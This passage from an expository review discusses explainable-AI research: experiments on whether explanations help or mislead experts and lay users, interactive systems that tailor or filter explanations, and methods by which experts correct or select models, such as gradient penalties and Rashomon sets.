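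The mere presence of an explanation may add to over-reliance. Nagendran and colleagues mention an earlier non-medical experiment in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, whether good or poor.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, looked for a similar effect in chess. They recruited online workers who knew the basic rules and gave them practice puzzles with recommended moves. One group got no explanations, another got empty ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous," and a third got informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All three groups then solved puzzles without help, and their scores combined speed with the number of moves they needed.

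The average score was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.102 after empty ones and 0.110 after none. Only the difference between informative and empty explanations was significant. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction or in how well they thought the moves had been explained.

Shymanski and colleagues take this as evidence that questionnaires can't distinguish good explanations from empty ones. Their participants were mostly not experts, and the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. A strong player would surely notice that "most advantageous" explains nothing. But an explanation of a medical prediction can be empty in a less obvious way, and even a doctor who is an expert on pneumonia may not know much about heatmaps.

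People can even find explanations helpful when those explanations make them worse at a task. In another experiment that Chen and Talwalkar describe, participants had to find the article that matched a short summary, as a stand-in for matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they chose less accurately than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

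### What an expert's knowledge can add

The best case for asking experts is that they know things the computational tests leave out. Covering the corner label can show that a network depends on it, but not that the dependence is a mistake. When a feature is less obvious than a label, such as a blood marker that might either cause the illness or be a side effect of its treatment, only a domain expert can judge whether the network is wrong to depend on it.

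This suggests dividing the work between a developer, who first tests whether the explanation is faithful, and an expert, who then judges whether the model *should* use the factors in the explanation. The expert then has a definite question to answer. Jabbour and colleagues' participants did not have one, because their task was to diagnose a patient, and noticing a defect in the model was only a means to that.

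An explanation can also help with a decision even if it describes little of the model. If a box on a scan draws a doctor's attention to fluid she had missed, she can check the fluid herself, and what else the network used hardly matters. The psychologists who had overlooked a patient's reported phobia benefited in this way. So did people in the article-matching experiment who saw a third kind of highlight, which Chen and Talwalkar's group had designed with an expert in peer review. It marked similar passages in the summary and the article, and people who saw it chose better than those who saw only the model's scores. Chen and Talwalkar stress that these highlights don't explain the model at all. The highlights give people information about the task, which is what Chen, Feng and colleagues' theorem suggests they need.

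Designers can also try to make experts less inclined to agree with the system. The two positive safety results in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* both came from systems built for this purpose. One deliberately adds friction to the doctor's work, and the other gives her contrasting explanations to weigh against each other.

Some philosophers and doctors think experts can use AI responsibly without an explanation of its outputs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus. They point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show they work. A doctor could judge a black-box model similarly, by asking how well it performed in tests and whether the people in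 its training data resembled her patient. She would need to ask these questions even if she had an explanation, because a model can give a rational-looking explanation for a wrong answer.

Opponents reply that a drug's effects usually carry over from a trial to ordinary practice, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had outperformed specialists during its development, but at a hospital in Thailand it couldn't grade many images because the lighting was poor. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from a model's training data and testing, which developers can disclose without explaining individual outputs. A staff member who knew both the clinic and the model's requirements might have predicted the lighting problem before the model was used on patients.

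## Systems that let people shape the explanation of a fixed model

In most of the experiments on experts' decisions, the researchers chose the explanation. Other systems leave the model unchanged but let a person influence which explanation she gets. Some let her ask follow-up questions. Others learn what she considers relevant and hide the rest, or use a language model to reword the explanation.

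### Asking for another counterfactual

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe Glass-Box, a voice-operated program that explains loan decisions. The model behind it is a decision tree trained on German credit records. Users play one of ten fictional applicants and can ask four kinds of question:

- "Why?" returns the counterfactual that changes the fewest features.
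- "Why despite?" returns one that leaves the features she names alone.
- "Why given?" returns one that changes the features she names.
- "What if?" returns the model's decision on an altered application that she describes.

To see what such a program has to compute, suppose a bank's decision tree approves anyone who meets all the conditions in one row of this table and refuses everyone else.

| Loan requested | Income | Savings | Time in job |
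|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £8,000 | At least £20,000 | Any | Any |
| Over £8,000 | At least £30,000 | Any | Any |
| Over £8,000 | Under £30,000 | At least £5,000 | At least 3 years |

A woman who earns £22,000 asks a bank for £10,000. She has saved £1,000 and has been in her job for two years, so the bank refuses her.

A loan applicant asks why she was rejected. The program finds the branch of the tree that her application followed, compares it with each approving branch, and counts the features she would have to change. One approving branch requires a smaller loan, another a higher income, and a third more savings and more time in her job. The first two each require only one change. Suppose the program picks income and reports that she would have got the loan if she earned £30,000.

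She can't earn more, so she asks why the bank refused her despite her income. The program discards every branch that requires a different income and sorts the rest again. It now answers that the bank would have approved a loan of £8,000 or less.

But she needs the full £10,000, so she rules out changing the loan amount too. The program has to keep her earlier restriction and apply both. This leaves only the bottom row, which shows that she would have got the loan with £5,000 in savings and three years in her job. She wonders whether the savings alone would be enough. The program can check this without a search. It changes her savings to £5,000, runs the tree again and reports another refusal. If she asks for another counterfactual under the same restrictions, it reports that there are none.

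She has received three different counterfactuals, all true of the same tree, and she did most of the choosing herself by saying what she couldn't change. The designers still did some of it, because they made the program count only how many features change. It therefore treats £8,000 more income and a £2,000 smaller loan as equally big changes.

Follow-up questions also give an applicant some protection against a bank that selects its answers to suit itself. Martens and colleagues imagined such a bank, which hid from a woman that it would have approved her if she were a man. The developers of Glass-Box marked some features as protected, and if a user asks whether a decision is fair, the program looks for a counterfactual that changes one of them. This search would miss discrimination through a proxy for sex, such as occupation.

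There is little evidence yet on how well this works for users. Sokol and Flach collected informal comments from six people with a background in AI and 11 visitors to a research festival, all of whom had shown an interest in the device. Many said the customised explanations gave them information they wanted that was missing from the first answer. Nobody tested whether they had understood it correctly. Users also tended to apply one person's counterfactual to similar people. At the invented bank, for example, asking for £8,000 would get this woman a loan but wouldn't help someone who earns £18,000.

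The bank also takes a risk, because each counterfactual reveals an exact threshold in the tree. With enough questions, someone could reconstruct the whole model and copy or game it. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing numbers with phrases such as "slightly older", though vaguer advice is less useful to an honest applicant.

### Filtering by what people consider relevant

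Follow-up questions work well when there are only a few features to rule out, but an attribution for a page of text may score hundreds of words. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes asking people what they consider relevant in a small sample of cases, then using their answers to filter the explanations of new cases.

Some participants said what they considered relevant, and others criticised the reasons the AI had given. In a second experiment, the judgements came from a panel of similar people. The system then predicts which of the model's reasons in a new case the person would consider relevant, and presents those selectively.

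Suppose a model decides whether film reviews are positive, and for one review it gives "dull" −0.4, "Tuesday" −0.3 and "charming" +0.2. If people have treated descriptions of the film as relevant and dates as irrelevant, the filter will keep "dull" and "charming" and drop "Tuesday". The model's score still depends on "Tuesday" as much as before.

Lai and colleagues found that selective explanations could reduce over-reliance on the AI and improve both people's decisions and their opinion of the AI. They attribute some of these benefits to the opportunity to give input, not only to the filtering. Having to say what matters may lead people to think harder about the case, whatever the system then shows them.

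### Choosing a method to fit the question

In *MetaExplainer*, Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) built a program that chooses between types of explanation, such as attributions and counterfactuals, for users who don't know the difference and so can't ask for them by name. They tested it on a model that predicts diabetes.

In one of their examples, the question is why a 60-year-old woman with a body mass index of 28 is more likely to have diabetes. A language model first turns the question into a structured request that specifies a contrastive explanation and the woman's age and body mass index. The program then looks up which methods can produce that type of explanation and runs one, in this case SHAP. Finally, a language model puts the output into words, following a template for contrastive explanations. The program can also give counterfactuals, similar cases, rules and descriptions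 of the data.

Errors can occur at each stage. The part of the structured request that specifies the patients had an F1 score of 59%. (F1 combines the share of the output that is correct with the share of the correct content that the output includes.) A mistake here can produce a good answer about the wrong patients. The final wording scored only 25% on an automatic measure of faithfulness to the material given to the language model. Chari and colleagues' headline figure of 70% faithfulness refers to the SHAP values before the language model put them into words.

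Twenty students and researchers who worked on AI then rated a sample of the explanations. More than 90% responded positively about trust and about whether the explanations satisfied their curiosity, and 67% said the program met their overall needs. The trust ratings gave little indication of how unreliable the wording was. Chari and colleagues ran their experiments in spring 2024, and newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

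### Correcting what people read into an explanation

A faithful explanation can still mislead someone who expects it to answer a different question. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each participant saw three explanations of one applicant's score: an attribution, a counterfactual, and curves showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

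The participants usually read correctly what an explanation showed. When they needed something it didn't show, they filled the gap with an assumption, usually without noticing. Seven of the nine treated the features in the counterfactual as the most important for the current score. All nine tried to judge importance from the shape of the curves. Four assumed from a negative attribution that a higher feature value would raise the score, which attributions don't show.

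Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because reading them correctly depends on details of the method that the explanations don't show. They first tried to fix this by showing all three explanations on one screen, and then by having a chatbot answer each question with a suitable one. Neither reliably corrected the mistakes. One participant ranked the features by their curves and then used the attribution to confirm the ranking, as if the two showed the same thing.

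Their Explanation Navigator adds a step in which a language model infers what the user wants to know and checks it against a prepared description of what the explanation on her screen can support. If that explanation can't answer her question, the program explains why and then shows her one that can. Ordinary code calculates the numbers, and the language model handles only the conversation.

In an online experiment, 316 people saw explanations in the form of either attributions or curves. Each format had three groups. The first had the explanation and a short note on what it showed. The second could also ask questions of a limited version of the Navigator, which pointed out when a question asked for more than the explanation could show but offered no alternative. The third had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. The right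 answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation", and the table gives the accuracy on those six.

| Explanation | No chatbot | Limits pointed out | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

With attributions, chatbot users' accuracy on the four questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. It would have fallen if they had simply chosen "cannot tell" more often after hearing the chatbot say "this explanation can't tell you that." (The overall scores that Xuan and colleagues report for attributions, 49.3% and 76.0%, are several points higher than these figures imply.) The chatbot groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may explain part of the gain. The experiment didn't test whether the improvement lasted or helped anyone make a decision.

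About 77.5% of the questions people asked the chatbots went beyond the explanation on the screen. The exact share means little because a language model classified the questions and everyone had to ask at least ten. The result still suggests that no single format would have answered most of their questions, even though nearly all of them were lay users looking at the same model.

### Wording for an audience

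*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that tailors explanations to the person receiving them, whereas the Navigator responds to what a person asks. COMPASS explains plans that assign tasks to robots and people, for example on a building site. The plans come from planning software rather than a trained classifier, but the problem of wording an explanation is much the same.

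COMPASS sorts users into AI experts, finance or administrative staff, and non-experts. It combines estimates of a user's attention and understanding with records of which explanations similar users accepted. The estimates are assumed to come from another program. COMPASS then chooses a level of detail, a tone and a format, and a language model writes the text. In a demonstration, COMPASS switched from paragraphs to a numbered list after AI experts rejected many paragraphs, and to a few bullet points when it estimated that a user was tired.

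Five academics with a computer science background each read 72 explanations and guessed the intended audience, to test whether the tailoring was noticeable. They were right in 49.8% of responses for the building site and 62.4% for a farm. Vázquez and colleagues put chance at 33.3% because there were three audiences, but readers could also answer "unsure", which they did about 11% of the time in one case study and 12% in the other. Guessing at random the rest of the time would have made them right in about 30% of responses. Both results are well above chance, though they come from only five people.

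The recognition rates varied a great deal between audiences.

| Intended audience | Building site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| Finance or administrative staff | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |

Readers recognised explanations for non-experts at roughly the rate of guessing. (The columns average 45.2% and 56.7%, lower than the overall figures, and Vázquez and colleagues don't explain the difference.) One reason may be that the test combined every audience with every tone, level of detail and format. Half of the explanations for non-experts were therefore meant to be formal and technical, so readers could reasonably mistake them for expert material.

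Telling a language model that the reader is a non-expert evidently doesn't guarantee a text that looks written for one. Recognizing the intended audience is also a weak test of tailoring, because an explanation full of jargon is easy to identify as meant for engineers even if engineers can't use it.

In a separate study, 32 people from the three groups rated an explanation, chose the level of detail, tone and format they preferred, and received a new version. For the building site, six of the 13 non-experts scored the new level of detail higher than the old one, and six scored it lower. The two scores are hard to compare, because participants first rated how appropriate the detail was and later whether it was better. But people in the same role didn't all react alike, so letting each person choose a style seems safer than assigning one by role.

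### What a filter can hide

COMPASS chooses its wording to maximise the chance that a user will accept the explanation, and accuracy is not part of the calculation. The language model still has the plan to work from, but if users reject explanations that mention awkward details, the optimisation favours styles that leave them out.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews. They found that people look at cues such as emotional tone and how much of the experience the reviewer describes. They then instructed ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain each result using these cues. They deliberately did not try to make the instructions reproduce how the classifier worked. In a study of 166 online shoppers, participants rated the written explanations better than highlighted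 words on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

Naveed and colleagues argue that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to help people make sense of a result. They are right that it isn't sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on what the person wants to know. A shopper deciding whether to believe a review can check for herself that it describes no actual use of the product, so it hardly matters if the classifier relied on something else. But if a website deletes her own review as fake and she asks why, an explanation built from other shoppers' ideas about fake reviews may be false, even if she finds it clear.

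The experiment can't show how much harm this would do. ChatGPT had classified every review correctly, so a more persuasive explanation could only make people more likely to accept a correct classification. The highlighted words also came from a different classifier, so participants weren't comparing two explanations of the same model. In one questionnaire item, participants had to say which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, which they had no way to judge.

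Filtering can mislead people even if every statement that remains is true. Suppose a pneumonia classifier's attribution gives 0.5 to the label in the corner of a scan and 0.2 to a cloudy patch in the lung. Doctors have trained the filter to remove labels as irrelevant to pneumonia, so it shows only the patch, with its correct value of 0.2. The explanation now seems more plausible because it hides the classifier's reliance on the label. Without the filter, a doctor prone to confirmation bias might have dismissed the label as a glitch, but she would at least have seen it.

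### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is to check each statement against the model before showing it. A counterfactual is easy to check, because the program can submit the altered application to the model and test whether the decision changes. This check matters most when the counterfactual comes from a stand-in model. For an attribution in words, the program can compare each claim with the calculated values and remove any that don't match. MetaExplainer's score of 25% shows that such checks are needed.

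These checks wouldn't catch the missing corner label, because the statement about the lung is true. To find omissions, the program can run the classifier with only the lung patch visible, which tests the shown reasons for sufficiency, and then with only that patch covered, which tests them for comprehensiveness. More simply, the program could warn that the filter has hidden 0.5 of the total 0.7, or about 71%, including the largest single contribution.

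Designers can also keep the unfiltered explanation available. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) displays three attribution methods next to rules extracted from the same model, so that experts can see where they conflict and compare the conflicts with what they know about the subject. Three specialists who tried it found it useful for identifying influential features and for not trusting predictions too much. The one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble relating the rules to the attributions.

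Showing users everything doesn't ensure that they understand it, though. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study used one explanation to confirm their misreading of another. XALIGN could lead to similar mistakes. It draws a large square where many rules mention a range of values, and a user could easily take the square's size for a large effect on the prediction. A doctor would probably get more from a filtered heatmap with a clear warning about the hidden label than from a full display that she has to interpret without help.

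Some people who tried Glass-Box had a different complaint, that they couldn't argue with the program or convince it that a decision was wrong. Another counterfactual can't help with that, because a correct explanation of a bad decision doesn't change the decision.

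## Systems in which an expert corrects or selects the model

In some systems, when an expert rejects an explanation, the system corrects the model or selects a different one. The expert is then using explanations to judge models, which is a different task from choosing among explanations of one model. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that a pneumonia classifier relies on the label in the corner of the scan. A doctor should accept the heatmap as an explanation because it is faithful, but reject the classifier because of what it shows. If the heatmap wrongly highlighted the lung instead, she would approve a defective model.

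### Editing a readable model

The simplest way to act on a rejected explanation is to edit the model by hand, which is practical only if people can read the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a model that predicts the risk that pneumonia poses to a patient. Caruana (2017) explains in a lecture that doctors could use such predictions to send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital.

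The model is a *generalized additive model*, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For example:

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The version used here can also include terms for pairs of features. Anyone can inspect the asthma term separately, and it was negative, which means the model had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk.

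Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) retell the case in *Right for the Right Reasons*, though they say the model predicted readmission to hospital, which Caruana treats as a separate study. They explain that pneumonia patients with asthma are in more danger than others, so hospitals had given them better care, and their recorded outcomes reflected that care. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have sent these patients home. Caruana, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, says that such patterns had kept earlier, more complex models out of use, and that the additive model's separate terms make the patterns easy to recognise and remove.

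More data of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma term described a real pattern and would have improved predictions for new patients at the same hospitals. The records included how patients fared with the care they received, but not how patients with asthma would have fared if they had gone home. Someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma had to supply that information and point out that the model's predictions would affect who got this care. For an insurer forecasting costs under existing practice, the same term might have been acceptable.

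The expert's knowledge has limits too. Removing the asthma term implies that asthma has no effect, which doctors also believe is false. They know the term should be positive, but they can't determine from the records how large it should be.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

An expert has to change a neural network through further training, because it has no asthma term to delete. In *explanatory interactive learning*, the system picks a case and shows the expert its prediction with an explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant features, she marks them. The system trains on her answers and picks another case.

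Ross and colleagues had already shown how to build such marks into the loss that training reduces. Their loss has three parts:

loss = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first part is the prediction error, which is small when the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes. For case n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives to class k.

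The middle part contains the expert's marks: Aₙ_d is 1 if she has marked feature d as irrelevant in case n, and 0 otherwise. The gradient ∂/∂xₙ_d measures how fast the log probabilities change as that feature changes. Squaring it makes the penalty positive whether they rise or fall, and λ₁ sets the penalty's weight relative to prediction error. The last part is a standard penalty on large parameters θᵢ, which discourages the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

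The expert's marks help when several models fit the bank's records equally well. Suppose a model scores applicants by a × income + b × savings, where both features are 0 or 1 and always match. Any a and b that add up to 1 reproduce every past decision, so they all have the same prediction error. If an expert marks savings, a simplified version of the penalty is λ₁b² for each applicant, which is smallest at b = 0. Training then gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the model uses only income and loses no accuracy on the records.

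Ross and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They put a grey square in a random corner of each training image and made its shade depend on the digit. In the test images, the shades were random. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. In one case, it read a 7 as a 3 because of the square. When the team marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares.

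λ₁ is hard to set because engineers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out data, and held-out data from the same source contain the same misleading clue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about equal. If λ₁ is much too high, the network doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

Good marks can greatly reduce the number of training examples a network needs. In another artificial task, the network could classify small images by whether their four corners matched or by the colours of three pixels in the top row. When the team penalised the network for using anything except the corners, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

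### Sugar beet and the gel beneath it

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the idea to a plant disease. They photographed discs cut from sugar-beet leaves, some healthy and some infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient gel. One set of images was in ordinary colour and the other was hyperspectral, which recorded many more wavelengths.

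The hyperspectral network was 99% accurate, which seemed too high for such a difficult task. Its heatmaps showed that it identified infected leaves from the gel they lay on, even when the leaves had visible spots. The gel under infected leaves did reflect light differently, so this method worked in the laboratory, but it wouldn't work in a field, where leaves don't lie on gel.

A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The team applied her rule to every image and retrained the networks with a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty. They had no test images without the clue, so they made some by replacing the background. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the accuracies for healthy and infected leaves. Guessing would score 50%.

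| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The correction seems to have made the hyperspectral network worse on the original images. The last two rows suggest that much of the 99% had come from the gel. After the correction, the network's heatmaps for infected leaves often highlighted the spots.

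The colour network was harder to correct and kept using the background to some extent, whatever settings the team tried. Schramowski and colleagues think the hyperspectral network could switch to signs of disease at wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't record. An expert can correct a network's use of a bad clue only if the data contain a better one.

The study shows that one sound rule from an expert can improve a network. It does not test the back-and-forth of explanatory interactive learning, because the physiologist did not respond to the model case by case.

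For models without gradients, Schramowski and colleagues turn the expert's marks into new training examples. They copy the case, keep its label and randomise the marked feature, so it no longer predicts the label. On pictures of clothing with misleading corner squares, adding one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A simulated expert that made no mistakes supplied the marks in this test.

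### Spreading one correction across many images

A more recent system, described in *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (Shaeri, Woo and colleagues, 2025), has people correct the model's output instead of its explanation. It is built for *segmentation*, in which a model assigns every pixel of a picture to a class such as sky, trees or buildings. The models take shortcuts such as treating anything blue as sky. The system highlights regions where the model is uncertain, where several models disagree, or where a heatmap suggests the prediction depends on colour or texture. The user reassigns the region to another class, and the system applies the same correction to similar regions in other pictures.

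Shaeri and colleagues report gains of up to 9 points in mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. They also report that users needed to do a quarter to a third as much annotation as ordinary retraining requires.

The system finds similar regions by comparing their colour and texture, so it could apply a correction to the wrong regions. If a user changes a blue region from "sky" to "building", the system could also relabel a patch of real sky of the same blue. The correction would then spread a new shortcut while removing the old one.

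### Searching accurate models for one that people can follow

Developers can also leave each model as it is and let people's responses decide which one to use. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, look for the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M),

where p(X | M) measures how well M fits the data X, and p(M) measures how interpretable people find it. Researchers usually replace p(M) with something a computer can count, such as the size of a decision tree. Lage and colleagues measure how long people take to work out what the model will predict:

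score for one case = longest time allowed − average response time.

If the limit is 60 seconds and people take 20 on average, the score is 40. Averaging this score over cases gives p(M), up to a constant factor.

Timing people is slow, so the search first trains many different models and discards any below a chosen accuracy. It tests a few of the rest on people, then uses a statistical model to estimate the response times for the others from their similarity to those already tested. Next it tests the model with the lowest value of

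estimated time − uncertainty.

Suppose the search estimates that people will take 20 seconds with model A, give or take 2, and 22 seconds with model B, give or take 6. Subtracting each margin from its estimate gives 18 for A and 16 for B, so the search tests B, which has a slower estimate but could turn out to be faster.

For neural networks, people read a small decision tree that imitates the network near one input. When the network makes the same prediction for all nearby inputs, there is nothing for a tree to describe, and the network automatically gets the best possible score for that case.

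The participants' response times showed trends towards different measures of simplicity on different datasets, so no single measure could replace testing with people. Lage and colleagues also mention an earlier case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Their own participants were machine-learning researchers, so a hospital would need to time its own staff. A model can also be quick to follow without making medical sense, such as a rule that predicts pneumonia whenever the corner label is present.

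### Choosing by domain knowledge

Experts can use their knowledge to choose a model from a Rashomon set, a group of models that are about equally accurate but can have very different explanations. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, suggest selecting among these models by robustness, fit with domain knowledge and how much they discriminate. For several models of COVID-19 deaths, they plot predicted risk against age for patients with and without other diseases. A doctor could reject a model whose curve falls where she knows the risk rises.

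*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* argues that showing users the whole set of good models could solve arguably the hardest open problem in interpretable machine learning, how to bring people into the process. Users could look for models that meet a requirement they had not thought of in advance, and developers would not have to write every requirement into the training procedure.

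Rudin and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when this is likely to work. If very different algorithms, such as neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression, reach similar accuracy on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large. A large set is more likely to include a simple model that an expert can read.

According to *VAR* (2025), programs can now list the complete Rashomon set for decision trees and generalized additive models, but only a sample of it for neural networks. A complete list may be too long to read, and many of its models may be nearly identical, so the expert needs a short list of models that work for different reasons.

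Ross and colleagues have a way to build one:

1. Train a model normally.
2. Find the features with the largest gradients in each case, for example those at least 67% as large as the largest.
3. Mark those features as irrelevant and train another model with the penalty.
4. Add the new model's main features to the marks and repeat.
5. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

With the bank's records, this procedure might first produce a model that uses income. With income marked, the next model would use savings. With both marked, the third would have nothing left to use and would do no better than chance, so the shortlist would contain two models. A loan officer could then choose the model that uses income because she knows that people repay loans from regular earnings.

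On the digits with grey squares, the second model on the list was as accurate as a network trained without squares, even though nobody had told the system that the squares were misleading. In some runs, later models partly went back to using the squares. A model's place on the list therefore doesn't show how good it is, and someone still has to recognise the good model. Ross and colleagues suggest that experts focus on cases where the models disagree.

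Choosing from a list also limits what an expert can correct. If every model on the list treats asthma as protective, she can only reject them all.

### How a correction can fail

A penalty applies only to the features the expert marked, but other features may carry the same information. Suppose the bank also records each applicant's account balance, which always matches her savings. After an expert marks savings, the model can use the balance instead. The penalty is then zero and the explanation shows no effect of savings, but the model still bases its decisions on applicants' wealth. Similarly, a classifier that stops using the label in the corner of a scan may still identify the hospital from the scan's contrast.

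The penalty also covers only small changes around the training cases. A model's score might jump when savings pass £5,000, even though no past applicant had savings near that amount. The gradient would then be zero for every applicant in the records, so the jump would add nothing to the penalty. An applicant who raised her savings from £3,000 to £7,000 would still get a different decision.

Experts can also be wrong. Schramowski and colleagues state that their method assumes both faithful explanations and correct feedback, and they leave the effects of wrong feedback to later work. The loss treats a true belief and a prejudice in the same way. In the fake hotel review example, a reader who marked "Chicago" as irrelevant would have removed a real clue. In Ross and colleagues' small coloured images, the corners were a valid clue, and penalising the model for using them reduced accuracy when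 training data were scarce.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that learns from a teacher who points out relevant features but sometimes breaks the rules of the exchange. The algorithm has a mathematical limit on how many mistakes it can make, which depends on how often the teacher breaks the rules.

A system can also question the expert. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) describe a program called FRANK that flags a new label when it seems to contradict an earlier one. They propose that it show the expert a very similar case that she labelled differently and ask what distinguishes the two. She might answer that one measurement is much higher in the new case, and the system could learn from that reason. This would catch carelessness and inconsistency, but not a false belief that the expert applies consistently.

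### How giving feedback affects trust

Correcting a system may change what people think of it, whether or not it improves. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems that never changed. Each system was right 80% of the time in all three rounds. Many participants were told that the system was learning from them, and they waited 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated.

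| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 crowd workers | 144 crowd workers | 94 computing students |
| Task | Check whether the system found the faces in 90 images | Check the topic of 45 textbook extracts | Same as experiment 2, with the order varied |
| Least feedback | Say whether the system was right | None | None |
| Most feedback | Also redraw the boxes around faces | Correct the topic and edit the list of influential words | Same as experiment 2 |
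| Effect of feedback level on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Estimated accuracy from first to last round | Fell | Rose | Rose |

In the face experiment, people who redrew boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only judged it right or wrong did. The abstract makes the stronger claim that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The team's 2020 study found both effects, but neither was significant in the expanded experiment, which reused the 2020 data for two of its four groups. The expanded experiment also can't compare feedback with no feedback, because everyone in it gave some.

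Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious mistakes makes people remember them, while editing a list of words feels more like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the experiments also differed in their materials and amount of explanation. Of these tasks, editing the words is closest to explanatory interactive learning, and it had no measurable effect on trust.

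The change in estimated accuracy matters more for anyone who corrects models. In both text experiments, people, including those who gave no feedback, believed the system was improving when it wasn't. An expert's impression that her corrections are improving a model is therefore poor evidence that they are.

### Testing whether a correction worked

A better-looking explanation isn't enough either, because the training rewarded the model for producing it. The strongest test uses data in which the suspected clue no longer holds. For the pneumonia classifier, these could be scans from a hospital that doesn't label its images, or one whose image labels are unrelated to who is ill. If the expert was right about the clue, the corrected model should beat the original on these scans, even if it does slightly worse on the old ones. The developers should not have used the new scans to choose λ₁ or to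 pick a model from the shortlist.

They can also add the label to some scans, remove it from others and count how many predictions change, but this would miss a model that had switched to using the image's contrast. Testing on scans from a new hospital is more likely to catch such a model, because the contrast and other signs of the old hospital change along with the label. Schramowski and colleagues ran a weaker version of the new-hospital test when they replaced the image backgrounds, since they removed exactly what the physiologist had told the network to ignore.

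New data can also show that the expert was wrong. If removing "Chicago" makes a review classifier worse on reviews of hotels in several cities, the developers should ask her to reconsider.

The asthma correction is much harder to test. Developers would need records of pneumonia patients with asthma who did not receive extra care, and no hospital could ethically withhold that care to collect them. Developers might find hospitals that treated such patients differently in the past, but they would have to account for every other difference between those hospitals and their own.
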